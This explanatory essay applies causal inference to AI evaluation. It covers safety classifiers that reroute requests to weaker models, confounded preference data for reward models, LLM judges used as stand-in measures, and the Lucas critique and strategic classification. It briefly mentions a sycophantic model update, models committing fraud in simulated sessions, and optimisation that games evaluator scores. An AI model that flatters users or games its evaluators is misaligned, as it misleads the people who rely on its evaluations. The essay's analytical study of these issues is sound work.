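Courthouse News reports on a later analysis of 758,027 New York decisions, in which the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That figure is a share of judges, so it doesn't support the outlet's conclusion that algorithms would be 20% more accurate.

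### Requests that the stronger model never answers

A classifier that reroutes requests creates selective labels too. When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires, the log contains the weaker model's answer and perhaps the user's next message, but not what Fable 5's answer would have led to. For requests that aren't rerouted, the log lacks the outcome of the weaker model's answer. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some of the requests they caught were harmless. Users' complaints can reveal some of those mistakes but cannot show how much harm the other reroutings prevented.

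Tests without the classifiers provide some of the missing evidence. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and in Anthropic's system card it scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing software exploits. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers detect these tasks and reroute them to Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the rerouting withholds a real ability. But the harm it prevents also depends on who sends the requests and what they would do with better answers, and the first users of Mythos 5 were approved cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

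According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several outside organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

Anthropic's August update to the biology classifier resembles replacing a strict judge with a lenient one. Fable 5 now answers requests that the old classifier would have rerouted, so their outcomes become visible. But strict and lenient judges in a court hear randomly assigned cases during the same months, while a comparison here would be between different periods. Liu and colleagues describe this problem with risk scores in criminal justice. The scores were often introduced alongside prosecution reforms, so either could have caused a fall in the jail population. The newly answered requests are also mostly ones Anthropic considered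 benign. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so the update doesn't show what would happen if Fable 5 answered them.

Running a strict and a loose classifier at the same time on randomly divided traffic would match the bail studies more closely. Human reviewers can provide a similar comparison without planning if flagged sessions go to whoever is on shift and some reviewers are stricter than others. A single automated threshold removes this variation, so replacing the reviewers with one classifier can make later decisions harder to evaluate.

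### Preferences as observational data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the data used to train reward models are usually observational, even though a rater sees both answers before choosing. They take the prompt and its two answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. The data don't show how the same rater would have judged other answers, including those the trained model will write later.

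Confounding arises because the person who writes the prompt often also judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and tend to like the jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices could learn that jargon is good for niche questions, when the data show only that experts like it. The model's score may then be wrong when a layperson asks such a question. Randomly assigning prompts to raters would remove the confounding, though experts and laypeople would still want different answers.

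The Bradley-Terry model predicts the choice between two answers using only the gap between their scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to only one prompt therefore leaves every predicted choice the same. The better of two dangerous answers may still get a high score, so a rule such as "send the answer if its score exceeds 2" needs evidence beyond the comparisons.

No reward model can learn from every possible text, so it has to generalise from features such as truthfulness and tone. Overlap then requires the data to include all combinations of those features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated choices from a known formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions the rest, and varied how strongly the two were correlated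 in the training data. They tested each reward model on pairs with the same correlation as in training and on pairs with a negative correlation.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changes, so a developer would not notice the problem from the usual test. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, close to the middle row. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this is a shortage of informative cases and not strictly a failure of identification, since unlimited data would still separate the two features unless they were perfectly correlated.

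Their second experiment reaches that limit. It uses the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and others judged harmlessness on prompts meant to elicit bad behaviour. Nobody rated the provocative prompts for helpfulness or the ordinary ones for harmlessness. Other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary the share of training pairs in which the prompt type matched the rater's objective from 50% to 100%.

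The experiment compared three reward models, all of which received the rater's objective. The simplest took it as an extra input. Another had a separate output for each objective, and the third added a penalty whenever a second network could predict the objective from the model's internal representation of the text. At a 100% match, all three did well on combinations in the training data but scored just under 55% on those missing from it, where chance is 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched pairs, and the third model gained most when the confounding was strong. Better design therefore helped only when the data had some overlap. The problem is harder in practice because real raters' objectives usually aren't recorded.

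Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so a reward model could succeed by learning the colours. Each comparison came with the reason that the cube was larger.

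Their method represents a robot's movements as a vector φ and the reason as a vector ψ, and splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

$$\varphi_{\parallel} = \frac{\varphi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \varphi_{\perp} = \varphi - \varphi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the part along ψ explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the rest to contribute equally to both scores, so that colour cannot explain the choice.

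On the picking task, an ordinary reward model was right 98% of the time with the usual colours and 54% when the researchers swapped them. Training on both tasks raised accuracy with swapped colours to 60%, and a simpler way of adding reasons raised it to 62%. The stricter version of the new method reached 82%, and 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. But on a pulling task, one of a set of four, it scored 86%, compared with 90.7% for a model trained without reasons.

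A program wrote these reasons, and they were always true, but human raters may misreport or not know why they chose something. A developer who collects reasons must therefore assume that raters explain themselves accurately, rather than that nothing else influenced the choice. The developer can at least test this assumption by changing the feature the raters named and asking them again.

### When the records are not enough

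If a quantity is not identified, the developer can collect different data. For reward models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend creating the missing combinations, such as complete answers that are also short. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) suggests assigning response templates at random so that format varies independently of content. For rerouted requests, a company could have the stronger model answer in a sealed test environment and ask experts to grade the result. That would supply the missing answer, but it would not show what the user would have done with it.

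Randomising the intervention addresses both confounding and lack of overlap. A company could leave a random share of an agent's runs uninterrupted, which is called a holdout. It could hardly do the same with requests for help making a pathogen, because wrongly allowing even one might be catastrophic.

The remaining choice is to report bounds, meaning the lowest and highest values that fit the records. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, and a classifier reroutes 50 of them to a weaker model. Of the 950 that the stronger model answers, 19 lead to harm. If it had answered all 1,000, the number of harmful outcomes would have been at least 19, if all 50 rerouted requests were harmless, and at most 19 + 50 = 69. In general, with Z equal to 1 when the stronger model answers and Y\* equal to 1 when its answer leads or would lead to harm,

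$$P(Y^*=1, Z=1) \;\le\; P(Y^*=1) \;\le\; P(Y^*=1, Z=1) + P(Z=0)$$

which here gives 1.9% to 6.9%. The gap between the bounds is the share of requests that the classifier reroutes, 5%, and a million more requests would not narrow it.

Suppose that one of the 50 rerouted requests led to harm even with the weaker model's answer. The actual total is then 20, so rerouting prevented somewhere between −1 and 49 harmful outcomes, and the records do not show that it helped. The share of rerouted requests that were dangerous to answer could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The records do show that the classifier caught at most 72% (50 out of 69) of all dangerous requests.

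Further assumptions narrow the range:

| What the developer assumes about the 50 rerouted requests | Harmful outcomes if the stronger model answered everything | Harmful outcomes prevented by rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 to 69 | −1 to 49 |
| Experts are right that 30 are harmless | 19 to 39 | −1 to 19 |
| As above, and the 50 are on average at least as risky as the other requests | 20 to 39 | 0 to 19 |

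The last row uses the 2% harm rate among answered requests, which implies at least one harmful outcome in 50. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* similarly uses experts, taking labels from their consistent decisions where outcomes are missing. But if all the experts share a blind spot, the bounds will be too narrow.

Bail researchers face the same choice between wide bounds and extra assumptions. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) finds that its New York records alone place no limit on the misconduct rate of defendants whom no judge would release. The paper narrows its estimates by assuming a limit on how often lenient and stricter judges disagree about the same person. It bases that limit on disagreement rates in other court data.

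A developer can sometimes act on wide bounds. The possibility of preventing 19 harmful outcomes may be reason enough to keep the classifier if rerouting has few drawbacks and a single harmful outcome would be a disaster. The same bounds give little reason to keep it when the requests are homework questions and the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

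## Choosing a measure to stand in for the outcome

Many logs lack the outcome that matters because it arrives too late or costs too much to observe. A support agent has done its job if the customer's problem stays solved a week later, and a medical answer is good if a doctor who checks it approves. Developers often rely instead on a stand-in measure, which statisticians call a surrogate. For example, they can get an automated evaluator's grade for every answer within seconds. The trusted measure is the expensive measurement closest to the outcome that matters, such as the doctor's verdict.

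Developers who use an evaluator to decide whether to change a system need to know whether changes that raise the evaluator's score also improve the trusted measure. The evaluator's agreement with people about existing answers is not enough to show this. Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure or tumour size instead of waiting years to observe survival.

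### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal criterion in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, Prentice called a measure a valid surrogate if a test of whether treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. With T for the treatment, S for the measure and Y for the outcome, the main condition is

$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

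Prentice required that once the measure S is known, the treatment T adds nothing to the forecast of the outcome Y. For an evaluator, S is the grade, T is the version of the system, and Y is expert approval, so among answers with the same grade, experts must approve the same share whichever version produced them. Prentice also required that the measure predict the outcome, and that any treatment effect on the measure bring a corresponding effect on the outcome.

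Correlation shows only that the measure predicts the outcome. The main condition for using the measure in place of the outcome is much stronger. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that this condition rules out any effect of the intervention on the outcome that bypasses the measure. An example of such an effect is that a longer answer takes more of the reader's time, whatever grade it gets.

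Even data that satisfy the condition can mislead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that Prentice's model leaves out common causes of the measure and the outcome. Easy questions, for instance, may lead to both high grades and satisfied experts.

The criterion is also hard to check. Schultzberg (2026) observes in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that an evaluator usually grades answers to a fixed set of test tasks, while the outcome concerns live users, so no single case has both a grade and an outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical trial protocols, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

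### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a measure that correlates with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for irregular heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. The drug reduced them and was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

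The same can happen with an evaluator that agrees with experts on 90% of answers. Suppose its mistakes depend on length: it tends to fail good answers that are short and pass bad ones that are long. A developer then changes the system so that it writes longer answers, and the padding makes some of them worse. Experts and the evaluator each grade 1,000 answers from both versions:

| | Old version | Longer answers |
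|---|---|---|
| Good answers that the evaluator passes | 650 | 630 |
| Good answers that it fails | 50 | 10 |
| Bad answers that it passes | 50 | 120 |
| Bad answers that it fails | 250 | 240 |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 87% |
| Evaluator's pass rate | 70% | 75% |
| Experts' approval rate | 70% | 64% |

The new version scores 5 points higher with the evaluator, but expert approval falls by 6 points. Prentice's condition fails here because experts approve 93% of the answers the evaluator passes from the old version but only 84% of those it passes from the new one.

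Agreement counts both kinds of mistake together, but they push the pass rate in opposite directions:

$$\Delta\,\text{pass rate} = \Delta\,\text{approval rate} + \Delta\,\text{wrong passes} - \Delta\,\text{wrong fails}$$

In percentage points, this is −6 + 7 + 4 = 5. An evaluator that agrees with experts on 90% of answers from each of two versions could misstate the effect of the change by as much as 20 points. This would happen if it wrongly fails 10% of the answers from one version and wrongly passes 10% of the answers from the other.

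Language-model judges are biased towards longer answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this by padding answers with a generic string of text. The rate of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Better judges reduce the problem, but a developer who wants to detect a change of 2 points can't ignore even the lower rate.

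Much smaller differences in a judge's accuracy can reverse a result. In Schultzberg's example, a judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones, and a change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. If the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, the pass rate falls from 58.55% to 58.3%, and grading more answers would make that wrong result more precise without correcting it.

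### Strong correlation, wrong decisions

*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies decision rules that choose an action for each case. It gives a model in which the correlation between a measure and the outcome it stands in for can be arbitrarily close to 1 while every decision based on the measure is wrong.

In terms of an evaluator, let A be 1 if the system writes a long answer and 0 if it writes a short one. Let X be 1 for an easy question and 0 for a hard one. Each value is a separate coin toss. The evaluator's score S and the experts' rating Y are

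$$S = A + \alpha X + \varepsilon_S, \qquad Y = -A + \alpha X + \varepsilon_Y$$

where the two ε terms are independent noise with variance 1, and α says how much an easy question raises both grades. A coin toss has variance ¼, so S and Y each have variance (α² + 5)/4. Their covariance is (α² − 1)/4, because X moves them together and A moves them apart. The correlation is therefore

$$\rho(S,Y) = \frac{\alpha^2 - 1}{\alpha^2 + 5}$$

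If α is 10, the correlation between the evaluator's score and the experts' rating is 99/105, or 0.94. A short answer to an easy question averages 10 on both scales, and lengthening it raises the evaluator's score to 11 and lowers the experts' rating to 9 on average. A rule that maximises the evaluator's score would lengthen every answer and lower the experts' rating of each by an average of one point. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the difficulty of the question, which the choice of length does not affect.

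A measure can also get the direction of every effect right and still lead to the wrong choice of cases when capacity is limited. Suppose, in an example based on another of Xu and colleagues' models, that extra computing time would raise experts' ratings by 3 points on each hard question and 1 point on each easy one, while the evaluator's scores would rise by 3 points on hard questions and 5 on easy ones. There are 50 questions of each kind, and enough extra time for 50. Choosing the questions with the largest gains in the evaluator's scores would give all the extra time to the easy ones and raise the experts' ratings by a total of 50 points. Choosing at random would raise them by 100 on average, and choosing the hard questions would raise them by 150.

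Xu and colleagues propose evaluating a measure by comparing such totals. Here the "regret" compared with the best rule is 100 points, the gain over doing nothing is 50, and the "efficiency" relative to random choice is −50. Estimating these quantities requires data on how the action affects the measure and data on how it affects the outcome, but the two datasets can cover different cases. Each dataset needs overlap and no unmeasured confounding, so ordinary logs may not be enough.

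No dataset shows how often an action improves the measure while worsening the outcome for the same individual, because nobody observes the same case both with and without the action. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the transformation of the measure that performs best in the worst case consistent with the data. When the data do not rule out serious misalignment between the measure and the outcome, their method gives the measure little or no weight.

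### Comparing the effects of changes

Medical researchers can check a surrogate measure across many trials. In the method *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes, each trial supplies one point on a graph of the treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the measure. A regression then shows how well the effect on the measure predicts the effect on the outcome. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate measures usually predict which patients will do better, but less often predict which treatments will work better. A measure may fail to predict a treatment's effect because the treatment affects the outcome directly, because other factors influence both the measure and the outcome, or because doctors change a patient's treatment after seeing the measure.

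Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies this method to AI products. Each past change to a system counts as a trial with two estimated effects, one on the evaluator's score and one on the outcome in an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to the old or new version. The analysis has to allow for noise in both estimates. If the true effects have a squared correlation of 0.6, but real differences account for only 80% of the variation in measured score effects and 50% in measured outcome effects, the apparent squared correlation is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. Subtracting the known sampling variances corrects for this on average.

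The decision rule then has three results: release the change, drop it, or run an A/B test. With X for the change in score and τ for the true effect on the outcome, the developer releases without a test only if

$$P(\tau \le 0 \mid X) \le 0.10$$

For an invented support agent with a squared correlation of 0.6, Schultzberg calculates that a change could be released without an A/B test if it raised the score by at least 2.94 points, and would be dropped if it lowered the score by more than 3.02 points. Under this rule, 14% of changes could be released and 6% would be dropped, so 80% would still need an A/B test even with this fairly strong relationship.

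Schultzberg also tested the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After correction for noise, the squared correlation between the effects on ratings and the effects on clicks was 0.023. The rule would have required ratings to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline had to be tested. The weak correlation is unsurprising, because clear headlines are not necessarily enticing. But the judge's ratings were precise, so checking precision alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

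The past changes must also resemble the new one. Suppose small prompt edits barely affect the score or the outcome, while model upgrades raise both. Across all the changes, the score and the outcome would be strongly correlated, even if you couldn't use the score to tell a good prompt edit from a bad one. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation is zero within each of two groups and 0.81 when they are combined.

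A measure that tracked the outcome across past changes may stop doing so as developers keep optimising for it, a form of Goodhart's law. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, argues for examining whether gains in the measure are matched by gains in the target. Its model is the Watt governor, which adjusts a steam engine's supply of steam to match demand. Suppose three rounds of optimisation each raise an evaluator's score by 4 points, while expert approval changes by +3, +1 and −2. Scores and expert ratings may still correlate well across all the answers, even though approval fell in the third round as the score rose. The proposal is conceptual and does not specify how large a mismatch should stop the optimisation.

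### Correcting an evaluator with trusted labels

Developers can also ask experts to grade a small share of the answers and use their verdicts to correct the evaluator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical screening. Let p be the evaluator's pass rate, q₁ the share of good answers that it passes and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. The corrected share of good answers is

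$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The experts' verdicts supply q₁ and q₀. The evaluator's two error rates must be the same in the labelled set and the test set, but the share of good answers can differ.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare this formula with prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the evaluator's average error on the labelled answers from its average score. They prove that prediction-powered inference gives less variable estimates in large samples, but it requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under evaluation.

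Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, instead fit a curve that converts each judge score into an expected trusted score. Here is how all three corrections would estimate expert approval of the longer answers in the earlier example, where the truth is 64%:

| Method | Labels from the old version | Labels from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75% | 75% |
| Correct for the two error rates | 77% | 64% |
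| Subtract the average error | 75% | 64% |
| Convert each grade to expected approval | 74% | 64% |

If the labels come only from the old version, every corrected estimate still shows an improvement on the original 70%, and correcting for the error rates makes the estimate worse. Enough labels from the new version fix the problem.

Lee and colleagues tested their formula on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged comparisons involving six models. In each of 100 trials, the researchers used a random 10% of the human-labelled pairs to estimate the judge's errors and tested the correction on the other 90%. The correction reduced bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough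 on this benchmark to beat using the human labels alone. Because both sets of pairs came from the same pool, the experiment doesn't show whether an old correction works on a new system.

Landesberg and Narayan tested this. They gave 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts to five systems: a version of Llama 3.3, the same system with a different random seed, one with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and one instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted scores. They fitted the correction on the first system's answers, then checked the average remaining error on each of the others.

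The correction passed the check on three systems, but it overestimated the unhelpful system's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that system excluded, none of the 95% intervals built from raw judge scores contained the true value, while about 95% of the corrected intervals did. The correction had a smaller effect on rankings. Raw scores ordered 90.9% of pairs of systems correctly, and a correction that accounted for answer length raised this to 94.4%.

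These figures measure how well a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one. If GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 both give a high score to an answer that an expert would reject, this design can't detect the error. The same check works with human labels, though, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting about 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new system.

One hundred expert labels are enough to catch large errors. In the example of longer answers, the correction that converts grades to expected approval is wrong by 10 points, and an average over 100 labels would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. An error of 2 points would usually go unnoticed, and many product changes have effects no larger than that. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,100 labels. Errors can also cancel out and leave an average of zero, such as when scores are too high on medical questions and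 too low on coding.

### Evaluation scores as grounds for release

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank used automated evaluators to choose which versions of a support agent to try on customers asking about bank card delivery. The evaluators checked, among other things, whether the agent had handled replacement cards properly, consulted the delivery data and kept its answers concise. Their accuracy against the majority verdict of three analysts ranged from 73% to 89%. The 89% came from a test set of only about 27 conversations, on which always giving the more common label would have scored 78%.

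Live use gave stronger evidence than the accuracy figures because it compared each version's effect on the evaluators' failure rate with its effect on customer satisfaction. Nubank excluded versions with poor evaluator scores and launched ten others, each to 1% of traffic at first. Versions that reduced the failure rate more also raised satisfaction more. The two best cut the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points and raised the satisfaction score by 37 points, while a version that barely improved on the evaluators brought almost no gain in satisfaction.

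These results support using the evaluators to decide what to test, but they are weaker grounds for skipping the test. The excluded versions never reached customers, so nobody knows whether the evaluators rejected any good ones. Successive versions added more tools and instructions to a very limited first version, so the ten data points are not independent, and large improvements may be easier to predict than small ones.

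The relationship between evaluator failures and satisfaction also differed between products. Nubank's debt-management agent raised satisfaction by 40 points while reducing evaluator failures by only 3.5 points. A rule fitted to the card agent would have badly underestimated that gain. Satisfaction is itself a stand-in, because a customer may be pleased with a repayment plan they later can't afford.

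Developers of frontier models have far fewer past releases to learn from. Schultzberg simulated a rule that aimed to keep harmful changes below 5% of those released without a test. Even with data from 100 comparable changes, the rule missed that target in 20% of simulations. A company that releases a handful of major models a year, each different from the last in many ways, cannot collect that much comparable data. The worst outcomes are also too rare to measure in a small rollout. OpenAI ran offline evaluations and a small trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update and still released it.

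Evaluation scores can justify delaying a release more easily than approving one. If a judge flags a simulated session in which a model commits fraud, a person can read the transcript and confirm that the model is capable of it. A low rate of flagged sessions is reassuring only if the simulations resemble real use and the judge recognises the new model's bad behaviour as reliably as the previous model's.

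## Checking whether the pattern will hold under a new rule

A developer can have unbiased records and a well-checked measure and still make the wrong decision, because both describe what happened under the old rule. Suppose a company finds that 80 of every 100 new accounts that send a burst of requests in their first hour belong to scammers. It starts suspending such accounts. If scammers learn to wait an hour on 70 of their 80 accounts and the 20 honest customers don't change their behavior, the rule suspends 30 accounts, 10 of which belong to scammers. The scammers' share of accounts that send an early burst has fallen from 80% to 33%.

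Economists were discussing this problem in the 1940s, as they tried to make statistical models useful for public decisions. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1943 comparison of astronomers with economic planners. A model that fits the past may be all astronomers need for a forecast, because they can't interfere with the events they predict. Planners intend to change part of the economy, so they have to know which of the old relations will stay the same afterwards.

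### Relations that survive a change elsewhere

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explained the difference with a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. This relation is good enough to drive by, but it may stop holding as soon as any working part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics will still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it holds when other parts of the system change.

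To make this more exact, Haavelmo imagined a list of all the ways the economy might realistically work, each weighted by its importance or credibility. The more of this list a relation holds in, the greater its autonomy. A relation derived from several others can never have more autonomy than any of them, and usually has less.

Many patterns that a risk classifier learns are like the one between pedal and speed. Suppose agents that run the same command three times usually fail. This pattern may depend on how the current model behaves when it is stuck, on tools that return the same error each time, and on a time limit too short for the agent to recover. A change to any of these could break the pattern. By contrast, an agent without permission to edit a file will fail to edit it whichever model is running, as long as the access controls work.

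Haavelmo also explained why a predictor may leave out the factor that a new rule changes. A factor has "potential influence" if changing it would change the outcome, and "factual influence" if its variation accounts for some of the variation in the data. If every agent in a log had two hours to finish, the time limit has no factual influence, and leaving it out doesn't make the predictor less accurate. A new rule that cuts the limit to twenty minutes could still cause many failures. Haavelmo thought economists had made the same mistake when they discarded parts of a theory that didn't seem necessary to explain past data, and then couldn't explain why their relations stopped holding.

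A pattern may have produced accurate forecasts for a long time only because nothing it depends on changed, so its record doesn't show whether it will hold under a new rule. Haavelmo thought that judging a relation's autonomy, or how well it holds when other parts of the system change, takes factual knowledge of the system, and he called such judgment an art. For a developer, that means asking what produces each pattern and whether the planned rule would affect those causes.

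### Different changes require different knowledge

In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak argued that what a decision-maker needs to know depends on the change they are considering. For example, suppose a monopolist can sell q units at a price of 10 − q, has no production costs and pays a tax of t on each unit. Its profit is highest when it sells (10 − t)/2 units. With a tax of 2, it sells 4 units and the government collects 8.

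If the tax will stay at 2, the government can forecast revenue from past sales alone. If it plans to raise the tax to 4 and the tax has varied in the past, it can fit a line to past taxes and sales without knowing why the line slopes down. The line correctly predicts sales of 3 units, which give a revenue of 12. But if the tax has always been 2, the government can't fit such a line, and assuming that sales will stay at 4 units gives a revenue forecast of 16, which is too high. The government then has to know the demand for the product and how the firm chooses its output. It needs the same knowledge to forecast sales if it replaces the tax with one on profits, under which the firm would sell 5 units.

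*Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2008) similarly distinguishes judging a past intervention where it happened from forecasting its effects in a new setting and from forecasting the effects of something nobody has tried. A company that has used thresholds of both 0.6 and 0.7 may be able to compare them from its logs. Forecasting the effects of the 0.6 threshold on a new product requires evidence that the new users will respond like the old ones. Replacing blocked answers with a call from a human reviewer may have no precedent.

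Heckman suggests describing an untried intervention by its characteristics. A new type of school, for example, may combine characteristics at levels already found in existing schools, so a model of how each one affects pupils can forecast the result. Similarly, a developer could describe an interruption by the length of the pause, the wording of the warning and the amount of work the agent loses. This works only if past interruptions varied enough in each characteristic and the model correctly represents how the characteristics combine.

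### How people's decisions enter the coefficients

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, applied this reasoning to the large economic models of the time. They had roughly the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where y is the state of the economy, x is a set of outside influences that includes government policy, ε is random noise and θ is a set of coefficients that economists estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists put different values of x into the model and kept θ the same.

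Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of firms and households, and that these depend on what people expect the government to do. Policy therefore needs an equation of its own, with parameters λ that describe the government's rule and a noise term η:

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

A new rule changes x directly and changes θ because people respond to the rule. Data collected under one rule let us estimate θ(λ) only for that rule. In the example of new accounts, λ includes suspending accounts after an early burst of requests, and θ includes the link between such bursts and scams.

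Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Some economists concluded that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product but can't tell at once whether a rise reflects stronger demand for it or a general rise in prices. They therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected:

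$$\text{output} = \text{trend} + s\,(\text{inflation} - \pi), \qquad s = \beta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

Here π is the average inflation that sellers have come to expect, and β is how strongly they respond to what looks like a better price for their own product. Individual prices vary around the general level with variance τ², and the general level varies around its expected value with variance σ².

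Suppose s is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend, and a statistician would see a stable trade-off. If the government then aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4% and output returns to trend. The slope s can also change: if β is 1 and the two variances start out equal, s is 0.5, but a policy that triples σ² reduces it to 0.25.

Lucas accepted that the econometric models forecast well. Forecasters regularly adjusted them to recent errors and paid little attention to data from before 1947. This kept short-term forecasts accurate but gave no information about the long-run effects of a different policy. Similarly, a company that retrains its classifier every month can have accurate predictions without knowing what would happen under a new rule. Even a performatively stable predictor, one that further retraining would leave unchanged,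 fits only the behaviour that its own use produces.

The errors can be large. A standard method for estimating the effect of tax credits on investment treated each credit as permanent, but firms have more reason to invest immediately if they expect a credit to disappear. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. Under his assumptions, introducing the credit would raise the amount of capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied.

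Lucas thought that economists could forecast how people would respond to a rule only if those people knew and understood it. He concluded that policymakers who want such forecasts must explain their rules to citizens. This argument for openness rests only on predictability. A company may have good reason to hide the details of a bioweapons classifier from attackers, but hiding them will make it harder to forecast how users will respond.

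Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Lucas gives one reason why regularities tend to collapse, which is that people change their decisions. A pattern may survive where nobody can alter it or has any reason to.

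### Gaming and improvement

Research on strategic classification applies the same idea to learned predictors. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe a person with features x who faces a classifier f. The person can change the features by an amount a, at a cost c(a; x), and chooses the change that maximises

$$f(x+a) - c(a;x)$$

In their example, a software company scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, so some applicants start contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the scoring has improved the applicants' skill. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra work raises applicants' scores without improving their skill. Data on past applicants may look the same in both cases.

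Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier brings about as

$$I(f) = E[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - E[Y]$$

where Y is the quality that matters, such as engineering skill. They call the result improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. This makes improvement a causal effect, with exposure to the classifier as the treatment.

Miller and colleagues show that you can't reliably judge whether a rule is safe by checking that its features cause the outcome. Suppose a platform flags agents whose logs contain many error messages. The messages don't cause failures, since bugs in the agent's code cause both. Developers who want to avoid the flag can hide the messages or fix the bugs. If fixing the bugs is easier, the rule will reduce failures even though it relies on a symptom.

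In their main theorem, Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a general procedure for designing classifiers that lead to improvement could use it to discover what causes what. Such a procedure takes the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, along with how hard each feature is to change, and either returns a classifier that produces improvement or indicates that none exists.

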